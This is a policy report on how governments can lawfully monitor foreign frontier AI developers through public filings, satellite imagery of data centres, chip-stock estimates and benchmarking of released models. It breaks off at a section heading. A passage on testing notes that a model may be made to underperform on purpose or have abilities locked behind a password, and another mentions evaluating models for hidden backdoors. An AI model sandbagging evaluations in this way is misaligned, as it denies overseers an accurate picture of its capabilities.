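# How governments can lawfully monitor foreign frontier AI developers, and where commercial secrecy stops them

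## What governments want to know about foreign AI, and how they can find out

Governments monitor foreign AI development to learn how advanced other countries' companies are in a technology that affects their own economies and security. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They are concentrated in the United States and China, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI if they wanted to, treats as the dominant actors. Any government can try the products a foreign developer sells, but it cannot see the developer's training methods, plans or internal models (models the company has trained and uses itself but has not released). The company has good commercial reasons to keep these secret.

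Governments have misjudged foreign technology before. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had pushed work on the first atomic bomb forward with too little caution. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a government-run AI programme, says there is evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress too. Governments also underestimate foreign progress. Many American policymakers seemed "completely caught off guard" by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), although some open sources had remarked on the company's importance months earlier. An overestimate can start an unnecessary race, and an underestimate can leave a government too little time to prepare. In DeepSeek's case, too few officials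 had absorbed the public warnings, which was a bigger problem than secrecy.

### Five questions and who can answer them

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists many things the United States would have to find out to measure its lead over China. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to build the means to halt AI development. They think a race for that lead is dangerous, but their list is useful even to readers who disagree. The table condenses the list and adds a question about the state's own intentions, making five questions in total. In the table, "compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

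| Question | Who holds the answer | Is it normally public? |
|---|---|---|
| What can the best internal model do? | The developer, and any testers it has let in | No |
| How fast is progress? | The developer; outside researchers for released models | In part, and late |
| How much compute is available? | The developer, its chip suppliers and data centre operators | In part |
| How well does the developer guard its weights? | The developer's security staff | Rarely in any detail |
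| What does the state intend to do with the models? | Officials of that state | In part |

The capabilities of released models are much easier to assess than those of unreleased ones. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), outsiders can fairly easily infer the rough level of widely used systems by watching their economic effects or trying them. For secret projects, the paper looks to human sources. Its optimism about the visible cases assumes that companies will deploy powerful systems widely because there is so much money in doing so. That assumption seems right for most products, but it is less safe for a model that a developer keeps in-house to speed up its own research, which is the kind a worried government would most like to know about.

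Release dates and test scores give a fair record of progress, but a model may have been working for months before the company chose to release it.

Compute is easier to monitor because it takes up space and draws power. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. He also points out that smuggled chips leave no formal records, and that a state may hold large numbers of chips in military sites that it will not open to anyone. Even a complete count would not show how a developer divides its chips between training a new model and serving customers.

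Outsiders can see almost nothing of how well a developer protects its model weights. Barnett and Scher treat this as a question for the developers themselves, since only they know which measures they have put in place. The answer still matters to foreign governments, because a third country or a criminal group could obtain a badly guarded model.

The state's intentions are a government's secret rather than a company's, and published strategies and budgets reveal some of them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes how researchers or other states can also look for AI-written text in a government's public documents, and so find uses of AI that its official inventories omit. This is evidence of what officials already do with the models, but only weak evidence of what they plan.

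### Home and foreign governments

How much a government can learn about an AI developer depends first on whether the developer is based in its country. The home government can pass a reporting law, inspect the developer's offices or fund a testing body. A foreign government has little of this power, except where the developer does business on its territory, and it often learns only what the developer or the home government discloses.

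That supply of published research can stop. In the United States, the testing body is a small unit of the Commerce Department long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. According to an Associated Press report of November 2026, carried in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. The centre receives 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Over the same summer, the White House was working out safety measures with AI companies, and Tucker (2026), in *The government's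 AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that the details of the process remained largely confidential. American officials may have learned a good deal from all this, but anyone abroad who relied on the centre's reports now has less information.

Barnett warns that without better visibility into AI development, even a developer's home government might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model exists until the developer has trained and released it.

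### Four lawful channels, and an unlawful one

Governments can learn about foreign AI developers through open-source intelligence, which draws on material that anyone can find or buy, such as research papers, company filings, job advertisements and commercial satellite images. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how such material might reveal AI systems slipping out of human control, values it as the only layer of monitoring open to people outside the intelligence services and the AI companies. It does not consider this material sufficient, however, and names limited access to semi-open and closed data as the main constraint.

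Governments can also test released models. They can buy access to a foreign model, or download it if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can run its trained parameters. Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, on which Guest was commenting, CAISI is to help evaluate adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities, including hidden backdoors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Barnett and Scher point out that tests can mislead, because a developer might make a model underperform on purpose or lock its best abilities behind a password, and that nobody knows how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

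People inside the company see more. They may be government observers, who report to a state, or embedded evaluators, who come from outside bodies and work with access to internal systems. In December 2026, American legislators were debating which to prefer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while two rival bills rely on independent organisations. All three bills cover American companies, so a foreign government would get the findings only if somebody passed them on.

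The last lawful channel is disclosure. A law may require a developer to report to its home government or to the public, or two governments may agree to exchange what they know. Disclosure can cover any of the five questions, including those that satellites and tests cannot settle. But the discloser chooses the wording, so the value of a disclosure depends on whether anyone can check it.

Taking trade secrets by improper means falls outside these channels. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. "Improper means" is the legal term for wrongful ways of getting it, such as theft, bribery, or persuading an employee to break a promise of confidence. A rival that works out the same training method independently, or reads it in a published paper, has generally done nothing wrong. The legal test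 is how the information was obtained, and the exact rules vary by country.

Writers on AI monitoring do not always separate lawful methods from unlawful ones. Barnett and Scher list spy networks and cyber operations together with public sources and interview programmes, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* groups spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews under one heading. This grouping makes sense for intelligence analysis, since all of these methods rely on people who know something, but the law treats them differently. An interview that the host country has agreed to is lawful, bribing an engineer is not, and a whistleblower's position depends on what local law protects. Unlawful methods may also be the most productive. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Chinese government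 may well be stealing weights from American companies, and may therefore have fuller access to their models than a US government that keeps to the rules. He offers this as a possibility, not a finding.

### Why the answers are worth money

Developers have commercial reasons, separate from national security, to guard their weights, training recipes and compute plans. Weights cost much more to make than to use. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculation, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the top open-weight models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied a model's weights could therefore run it without paying to train it.

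A recipe is the set of methods, data choices and settings that a developer uses to turn chips into a capable model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. Even a threefold fall saves a lot of money. If one developer kept a year's gains to itself, a rival who learned them could match its results with a third of the compute it would otherwise need, or less. In practice, some of the gains are published in papers, so what a company keeps secret is worth less than this.

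Compute plans are valuable because a competitor who knows the size, location and timing of a developer's next data centre can guess when the next model will arrive, and can bid for the same chips and electricity.

Monitoring is difficult because security officials and competitors often want the same facts. If a developer's internal model had just completed a long research project without human help, an official in another country would want to know because such a model might soon speed up everything else the company does. A competitor would want to know because the result proves that the approach works, and if the report included the amount of compute used, the competitor would also know how much to budget for.

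Asking for less information helps up to a point. An official worried about weapons can ask whether a model gives real help in designing one, without asking for the recipe. But a competitor could still learn something about what is possible from a bare "yes", and a foreign government is hard to trust with that answer because it may own, fund or favour the competitor. Among the IAPS researchers who commented on the Action Plan, Christopher Covino warned that unreleased models and research could benefit foreign adversaries if compromised, while Oscar Delaney wanted American developers to be more transparent because of the risks from those same internal models. A confidential report to Washington would satisfy both men, but it would not help the British or Chinese governments.

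### From a customer's view to tracking rivals

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, made an early case for monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They proposed that governments build a standing capacity to measure AI. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean doing so continually to detect changes. They thought the data was already available, because the field published openly, ran public benchmarks and often reported how much compute its experiments had used. A government could therefore count papers by country, track benchmark scores, and estimate who controlled the talent, data and chips.

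Two of the uses they had in mind apply directly to foreign developers. Governments could compare the strength of different countries' AI research and industry, and build early warning systems. They argued that training language models with more compute increases the models' potential for benefit and harm, so an official who watches where large amounts of compute are in use can tell which companies will probably have powerful systems next.

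In a footnote, they also limited monitoring to what is commercially available, as an ordinary customer would see it. They did not ask for privileged access to a company's internal intellectual property, though they allowed that security work would sometimes draw on classified data or on confidential sharing between industry and government. This limit was modest, and it suited developers, one of which employed Clark. It may have mattered little in 2021, since their examples included face recognition and image classification, where public research gave a good idea of what companies could do. Applied to frontier developers now, the limit leaves the first question in the table unanswered.

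Barnett asks for much more in an August 2026 paper. He worries that governments may one day want to restrain AI development but be unable to, because chips have spread too widely or someone has already trained a model too dangerous to contain. A state that holds back alone risks falling behind its rivals, so it needs some assurance about what they are doing. Since nobody knows when it will be too late to act, he wants governments to start monitoring early. At home, he wants mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware, with audits, staff interviews and resident inspectors, modelled on nuclear regulation, as further options. He also thinks governments should track progress in other countries, to judge the overall risk and to notice when a rival nears a dangerous threshold.

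Barnett proposes domestic monitoring tools that a legislature could enact, but he has fewer options for monitoring AI development abroad. He suggests locating foreign chip stockpiles and using diplomacy to arrange a reciprocal exchange of information about the sites of major data centres and the state of internal capabilities. Using the rest of his domestic tools abroad would require the other government's consent.

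A government can want this information without sharing his fears. The Action Plan is mostly about winning a technological competition, but it also calls for monitoring "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists the Department of Energy, CAISI and the National Security Council among the bodies that are to assess them. However, a government that wants to win would like to see its rival's internal models while keeping its own hidden, whereas Barnett's scheme works only if each side lets the other look.

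## Public documents, satellite images and power use

A government can study public material about a foreign AI developer without an agreement with the developer or its home government. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used the share prices of publicly traded companies to infer that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* cites this as proof that secrets leave traces in public data.

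An analyst begins with a question narrow enough to answer with public evidence, such as how much power a data centre can supply to its chips. She gathers relevant documents and physical evidence, checks them against one another, and reports a range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, used this method on Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that serves OpenAI. It obtained six figures for the site's power capacity, some from direct reports and others derived from the cooling equipment or the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW) per building, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 147 MW as the most trustworthy value. Agreement between figures strengthens an estimate only if their sources are independent, which news stories repeating the same company announcement are not.

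### What developers and governments publish

A frank research paper can beat every other public source. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. It said that training had taken about 2.79 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, and that the model had read 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) while using 37 billion of its parameters at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about

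6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The chip-hours, which come to about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, provide a check. They imply that each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, around a sixth of its maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That rate is believable, so the two disclosures are consistent. The report also estimated that training cost about 5.6 million dollars, but this covered only the final run, at an assumed rental price, and excluded earlier research and failed experiments. Many readers mistook it for the cost of developing the model.

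Job advertisements and patents are weaker evidence. An advertisement for engineers to run very large training clusters suggests that a company plans to use such clusters, but companies advertise some posts that they never fill. Patent offices usually publish an application about eighteen months after the company files it, and by then a frontier developer may have replaced the relevant model more than once.

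Procurement notices offer evidence of a state's own intentions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied those of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) for several years. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to identify what it wants from AI in command, surveillance and targeting. Requests show only what the army would like to have, while award notices show what it agreed to pay for and whom it chose. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military Civil Fusion* used 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, which named 1,560 winning organisations. Among the 338 that had won at least twice, it found that state-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing ties to the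 army still led.

These are large samples, but the PLA chooses what goes into them. In an earlier study of 343 AI equipment contracts, picked from more than 66,000 procurement records of 2020, CSET noted that the PLA closely guards its actual technical capabilities. The most sensitive purchases are presumably missing, and a notice does not show whether the product worked. Still, procurement records can link an army to a particular developer. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* cites Cheung and Lau's compilation of PLA records from the second half of 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

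China also publishes a register of generative AI services. Companies must register a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The register lists each service, the company behind it, the company's region and the date. It included 302 services at the end of 2024. Foreign officials can use it to find new companies and see when their products reached the market. It does not help with internal models, because companies do not have to register models they use only in-house.

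Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors things they would rather keep from competitors. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus showed that it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, roughly seven times its revenue, and that most of that went on computing services. These figures indicate the scale of Zhipu's effort, but to convert the computing bill into chip-hours, an analyst has to guess what Zhipu paid per hour. The total also does not separate final training runs from earlier experiments.

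SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), gave more physical detail in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the company's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, quotes three passages from the filing. The first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 processors (an Nvidia AI chip) and about 210 MW of "compute power". The second has 110,000 of the newer GB300 processors and 220 MW. A further expansion adds at least 220,000 GB300s and more than 400 MW. The filing therefore gives outsiders chip counts, power figures and a location, and SpaceX could be held legally liable if they are false. The figures do not show how many of the chips are training a new model at any given time, or for whom.

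### Reading a data centre from above

Most sites have no prospectus, so analysts study satellite images of the buildings. A modern AI data centre gives off so much heat that part of its cooling equipment has to be outside, on the roof or beside the walls, where it is visible. Epoch also looks for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse, although Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building, with only the cables coming out.

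Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear land and put up walls. To count cooling fans, Epoch buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then converts the number and size of the fans into the amount of heat that the equipment can remove. Since almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, this gives the power available to the computing hardware, which Epoch calls IT power:

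IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the site corresponds to almost exactly the same capacity.

Cooling equipment is sometimes misidentified or hard to see. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of the company's own chips. Epoch estimates that its figures for IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. It also reports that its cooling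 model produced results that were 77 to 118 percent of reference values, but it had tuned the model on the same reference data, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

The method also works in China, though with fewer public documents to support it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks each building on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch judged the first building operational in June 2025, once the structure was complete and satellite images showed coloured smears from the moving blades of some cooling fans. In March 2026 it saw condensed water vapour above the same building's cooling towers. Another building had new cooling towers that month, but there was no vapour and a crane still stood over it. Epoch waited until May to judge that building operational, when its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. For a third building, Epoch had a local government notice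 that the operator had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026.

Epoch AI's change log, *AI data centers updates*, records that on 6 November the institute cut its estimate for the campus from 184 to 170 MW of IT power, and from the equivalent of 89,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, to 81,000. In the same revision it concluded that some of the chips were an older model. As a check, Epoch compared 286 MW of cooling capacity across four buildings, not all in use, with a substation rated at 304 MW and backup generators rated at 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch cannot see which chips are inside, so it infers them from Huawei's sales. It then multiplies the buildings' capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for server racks in the area. If the racks were full, the number of chips would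 be nearly a third higher.

Even correct power figures can be misleading when compared across countries. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2 has about 1,180, so the American site gets roughly two and a half times as much computation from the same electricity.

A government may also want to know what a site is used for, which satellite images seldom show. According to people familiar with the matter, cited in a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at another data centre in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them to serve customers and has no current plan to train models on them. The building would probably look much the same from above if it were used for training.

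Nobody has mapped all the sites. Epoch estimates that its database, most of it American, covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Governments can also buy commercial analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells companies a data centre model that relies partly on satellite imagery. Governments and researchers routinely buy satellite pictures, although an American court once held, in a trade secret case, that photographing a competitor's unfinished plant from an aircraft was improper.

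### How much training could Colossus 2 support?

Colossus 2 is a good worked example because both the images and the filing are public. Epoch AI has put the site's IT power at about 946 MW since mid-June 2026. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks it second, behind New Carlisle, an Amazon site that serves Anthropic and has about 1,037 MW.

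The 946 MW figure comes more from the filing than from the satellite images. The S-1's three power figures add up to 830 MW. Epoch believes that by "compute power" the company meant the power of the servers alone, so it multiplied 830 by 1.14, its standard allowance for other computing equipment, to get 946. If SpaceX meant all the computing equipment, the right figure would be 830. The physical evidence also suggests a slightly lower figure than 946, since Epoch calculates that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. All of these figures are close enough to show that the company did not invent the site's size, but they are not four separate confirmations of 946.

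The number of chips, N, is the site's power divided by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

N = site power / power per chip.

The S-1 lists 946,000,000 watts of power for Colossus 2 and chip counts that add up to 440,000, which implies about 2,150 watts per chip. Using that figure to estimate the number of chips at Colossus 2 is circular (N = 946,000,000 / 2,150 = 440,000), since the power and the chip counts come from the same filing. But it can be used to estimate the number of chips from the power at a site that has the same chips and no filing.

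The second step converts chips into training compute, C:

C = N × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Epoch gives the site's peak speed as 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 5 × 10¹⁵ for each chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves in practice. DeepSeek's figures for V3 implied about 17 percent, and 30 percent is a reasonable guess for a newer run on better-suited hardware. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), then

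C = 440,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table varies one input at a time. The range for power uses Epoch's factor of 1.4, which suits a site without a filing. The lower figure for power per chip is based on a rival count of roughly 550,000 chips at the site, from the commercial data provider Cleanview. The slower chip speed is for Nvidia's B200 in an ordinary server. The ranges for the last three inputs are illustrative.

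| Input | Central value | Range tried | Resulting training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 946 MW | 676 to 1,324 MW | 4.1 × 10²⁷ to 8.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Power per chip | 2,150 W | 2,280 to 1,720 W | 5.4 × 10²⁷ to 7.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Peak speed per chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ per second | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁷ to 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation | 30% | 17% to 40% | 3.2 × 10²⁷ to 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Length of run | 100 days | 60 to 180 days | 3.4 × 10²⁷ to 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
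| Share of the site used | 100% | 25% to 100% | 1.4 × 10²⁷ to 5.7 × 10²⁷ |

The estimate is 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with every input at its low end and 2.4 × 10²⁸, about eighty times as much, with every input at its high end. Errors rarely all go in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. Most of the spread comes from utilisation, length of run and share of the site, which depend on decisions inside the company and account for a factor of about 28. The three hardware inputs, which images and filings can improve, account for a factor of about three, so a sharper satellite picture would hardly reduce the total uncertainty.

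The estimate still has some value because its lowest figure is nearly ninety times the compute that DeepSeek used for V3. An official can be confident that the site could support a far larger training run than that one, but not that such a run has happened. Epoch lists the users of Colossus 2 as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. The estimate does not show how these three divide the chips among themselves, or between training and serving customers. A site may also run below its power capacity for weeks, and a developer might link several sites for one run, so the capacity of a single site does not limit the run's size.

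The result also does not measure how well a developer uses its compute. Barnett cites efficiency gains of at least threefold a year, so two companies with identical sites could produce quite different models. Somebody has to test a model to know what it can do.

### Power lines and chip shipments

Grid operators announce large new connections, so electricity records can supplement photographs, but a developer in a hurry may generate its own power. According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 has no utility power, so grid records alone would miss one of the largest AI sites in the world. Its turbines are across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests the company may have hoped for faster approval there. American developers normally need an air quality permit for such turbines and for diesel backup generators, and their applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.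 Local rules on publishing these applications vary across the United States, and much more across the world.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should mainly track chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. They point out that covert sites may be hard to find and that advances in distributed training will let many small sites act as one large one, whereas few companies can make the chips. Their scheme depends on inspections or on location devices in the chips, and both require the other side's agreement. Using only public sources, an analyst can add up chip sales and production and estimate how many more were smuggled.

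Aqib Zakaria estimated China's total for ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. His article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. His colleague Nick Corvino checked the total in a companion article, starting from demand. He estimated that serving all of China's AI users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, and divided by 55 percent because chips that serve users sit partly idle. This gave him about 431,000, to which he added 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the national stock is in use at any moment, and got 2.8 million.

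Corvino and Zakaria had not compared notes beforehand, but the match between their estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. In his last step, Corvino multiplies his result by five because he assumes it covers a fifth of the total, a share he bases on conversations and common opinion. He considers anything from 10 to 30 percent possible, which would put the total between about 1.9 and 5.6 million. He concedes that both men may be wrong in ways that cancel out, and Zakaria claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Part of the difference from the other two estimates may reflect their dates, since the stock grows quickly. All three estimates lack clear data on smuggling and remote rental. Zakaria wants the US government to make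 cloud companies identify their customers, which would replace a guess with a record that only the US government could read.

The Institute for Progress also shows that compute and capability are only loosely connected. It estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much compute for training as China, yet finds leading Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. It attributes part of this to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. An analyst who compared the two countries using a perfect count of their chips would have expected a much wider gap.

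### Looking for AI in official prose

Analysts can also look for signs that a foreign government itself uses AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a pilot study by Atkinson and O'Bryan, draws on 3,068 documents from ten public sources, six Chinese and four American. The Chinese sources included the internet regulator, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the army newspaper *PLA Daily*. The American ones included the army journal *Military Review* and news from the defence research agency DARPA. The study compares documents from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before language models reached a mass market.

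The researchers ran every document through Pangram, a commercial program that splits a text into passages and estimates what fraction of it a language model wrote. In 2021 the fraction was close to zero in every source. By 2026 four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant rise. The average reached 7 percent for the Chinese sources (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 12) and 5 percent for the American ones (1 to 11). These intervals overlap too much to rank the two governments.

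Scores also varied within each country. Two of the highest Chinese scores were for the internet regulator, at 13 percent, and the science ministry, at 11 percent. The regulator writes many of China's rules for generative AI. In the United States, *Military Review* and DARPA news showed signs of AI use, while White House science policy releases and AI-related entries in the *Federal Register* showed none. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI use in their Chinese sample is closer to policymaking. The evidence for that is thin, because the White House sample for 2026 contained five documents and the DARPA sample thirteen. The scores also don't show whether a press officer used a chatbot to polish an announcement or a minister's adviser used one to draft a rule.

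Independent studies have rated Pangram well in English, but few have tested it in Chinese, and the company that makes it helped to pay for the research. Writers who know about the monitoring can also disguise their text. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose measuring a fixed set of sources every month to show analysts where a closer reading or a search of procurement records would be worthwhile. They do not claim that a rising score proves much by itself. Better detectors might one day identify which company's model wrote a passage, which would be much more useful to a foreign government than the present scores.

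### How sources close

Atkinson and O'Bryan also found that public sources can disappear, a problem that affects every method in this section. When they went back to check the Chinese science ministry's 2025 announcement of ethics guidelines, the page and both documents linked from it were gone from the ministry's website. The site keeps only material from late 2023 onward, so they had to take all of the ministry's briefings from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public collection of saved web pages. They did the same for *PLA Daily*. Some of these removals may be routine, but a monitoring body would still need to save copies early.

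Other restrictions are deliberate. China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, with effect from 1 July. The earlier law dealt mainly with state secrets and intelligence. The revised definition of espionage also covers obtaining "other documents, data, materials and items" that relate to national security and interests, on behalf of a foreign spying organisation or, in many cases, any other foreign body. The law does not define those interests closely, so a researcher in Beijing who compiles public records on chip purchases for a foreign client cannot be sure that the work is legal. An analyst abroad who reads the same records runs much less risk unless she travels to China.

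Police began to act before the revision took effect. In March 2023 they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for prospective investors and partners, and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities later fined the firm about 1.5 million dollars for conducting statistical surveys without approval, an offence distinct from espionage. In May state television showed raids on Capvision, a consultancy that pays specialists to answer clients' questions, and accused it of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information from people in protected industries. Capvision's work was more like interviewing insiders than reading documents, but the broadcast was also a warning to anyone in China who might help a foreign researcher do either.

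Access to databases narrowed in the same months. CNKI, China's main collection of academic papers, told foreign universities that from April 2023 it would suspend their access to some of its material, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Foreign users of Wind, a financial data service, lost access to some company records. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May that American think-tank studies based on Chinese open sources, including CSET's, had helped to prompt the restrictions. Researchers who publish a finding can therefore lose access to the source behind it. Think tanks publish to influence policy, as CSET did again in April 2026 with *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws its evidence from PLA procurement documents. An intelligence agency can avoid the problem by keeping its findings secret,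 but then nobody outside can check its conclusions.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, out of concern that they might disclose confidential information. *The Information*, a technology publication, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Specialists have long learned from conversations at conferences which methods work and which research groups are serious, and such restrictions prevent some of those conversations. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government has not published any such rule.

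Despite all this, outsiders could still learn a lot about Chinese AI in 2026. The PLA kept publishing notices after the revised law took effect, and CSET's recent studies use documents from as late as December 2024. Epoch was still finding local government notices about Horinger in September 2026, and Chinese law does not stop satellites from photographing the campus. Outsiders seem to have lost the most access to interviews, company records and the local research that helps foreigners interpret documents correctly.

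American developers now disclose less in their own papers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Whittlestone and Clark based their 2021 monitoring proposal on the assumption that the field would keep publishing openly.

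The information still public about American developers increasingly comes from documents they must produce for investors, for local permit offices or by law. These documents are more useful for studying developers' finances and electricity use than their methods. The pattern is nearly reversed for Chinese developers. DeepSeek's paper on V3 gives enough detail to calculate the training compute within a narrow margin, while estimates of China's total number of chips differ by more than a million.

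## Testing a foreign developer's released models

A government can test a foreign model without the developer's help. It can run an open-weight model on rented chips, and it can reach a closed one through an API, a paid connection that lets other software send questions to the model. Officials give the foreign model and several domestic ones the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers, and compare the scores. This is easier for the US government than for the Chinese government, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American ones are closed and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells access in China.

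Downloading a model also gives the tester more control. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai never saw the test questions, so it could not train its next model on them or recognise CAISI and give it better answers.

### How to compare two countries' models

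Scores depend on the test conditions as well as the model. A model that is allowed to write more text or take more steps usually solves more tasks. CAISI therefore gives every model the same text allowance for each task and the same agent software, which lets the model run commands and read the results. It uses the developer's recommended settings. It also repeats one or two of the developer's tests, and if the scores match, its copy of the model is probably working properly.

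CAISI compares costs by adding up what it costs to run each model on the tasks that both models solve. Price per token alone would be misleading, because a model with cheaper tokens may use far more of them.

CAISI combines the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the full table of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is

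p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task are therefore about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed 93 percent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI estimates when the best American model was about as able as the Chinese one is now. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

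The formula gives a model one number for ability, even if the model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, so the gap in months depends on the mix of tests.

### What CAISI found

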